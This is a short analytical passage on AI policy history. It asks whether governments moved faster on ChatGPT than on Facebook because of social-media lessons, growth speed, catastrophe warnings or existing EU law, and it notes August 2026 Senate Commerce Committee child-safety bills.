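Governments could have responded quickly to AI for other reasons. ChatGPT grew so fast that regulators had less reason to treat it as a fad. Altman asked Congress for regulation, which made it easy to hold a friendly hearing. Warnings of catastrophe made AI a matter of national security, which Facebook was not in its early years. China acted quickly against both technologies, blocking Facebook in 2009, but its concern with political control explains this better than any lesson about protecting users.

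The lesson of social media also can't have been enough to produce binding rules, because American and European lawmakers both watched platforms grow and only the Europeans passed a general law on frontier models. The Europeans already had a bill under way, and a privacy law in force that they had written partly with social networks in mind. Experience with platforms probably helped more through the laws and regulators it produced than through lawmakers' regrets. The response to TikTok would be a useful check, because TikTok spread worldwide after Facebook's troubles had begun but without warnings of catastrophe. If governments reacted to it as fast as they did to ChatGPT, fear probably wasn't the main reason for their quick response to AI.

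Congress now handles social media and AI partly together. In August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved both the Kids Online Safety Act, which deals with social media, and a child-safety bill for chatbots, Transformer reported. Facebook was 22 years old and ChatGPT was three, so what looks like a faster response to AI may partly be a late response to both technologies.
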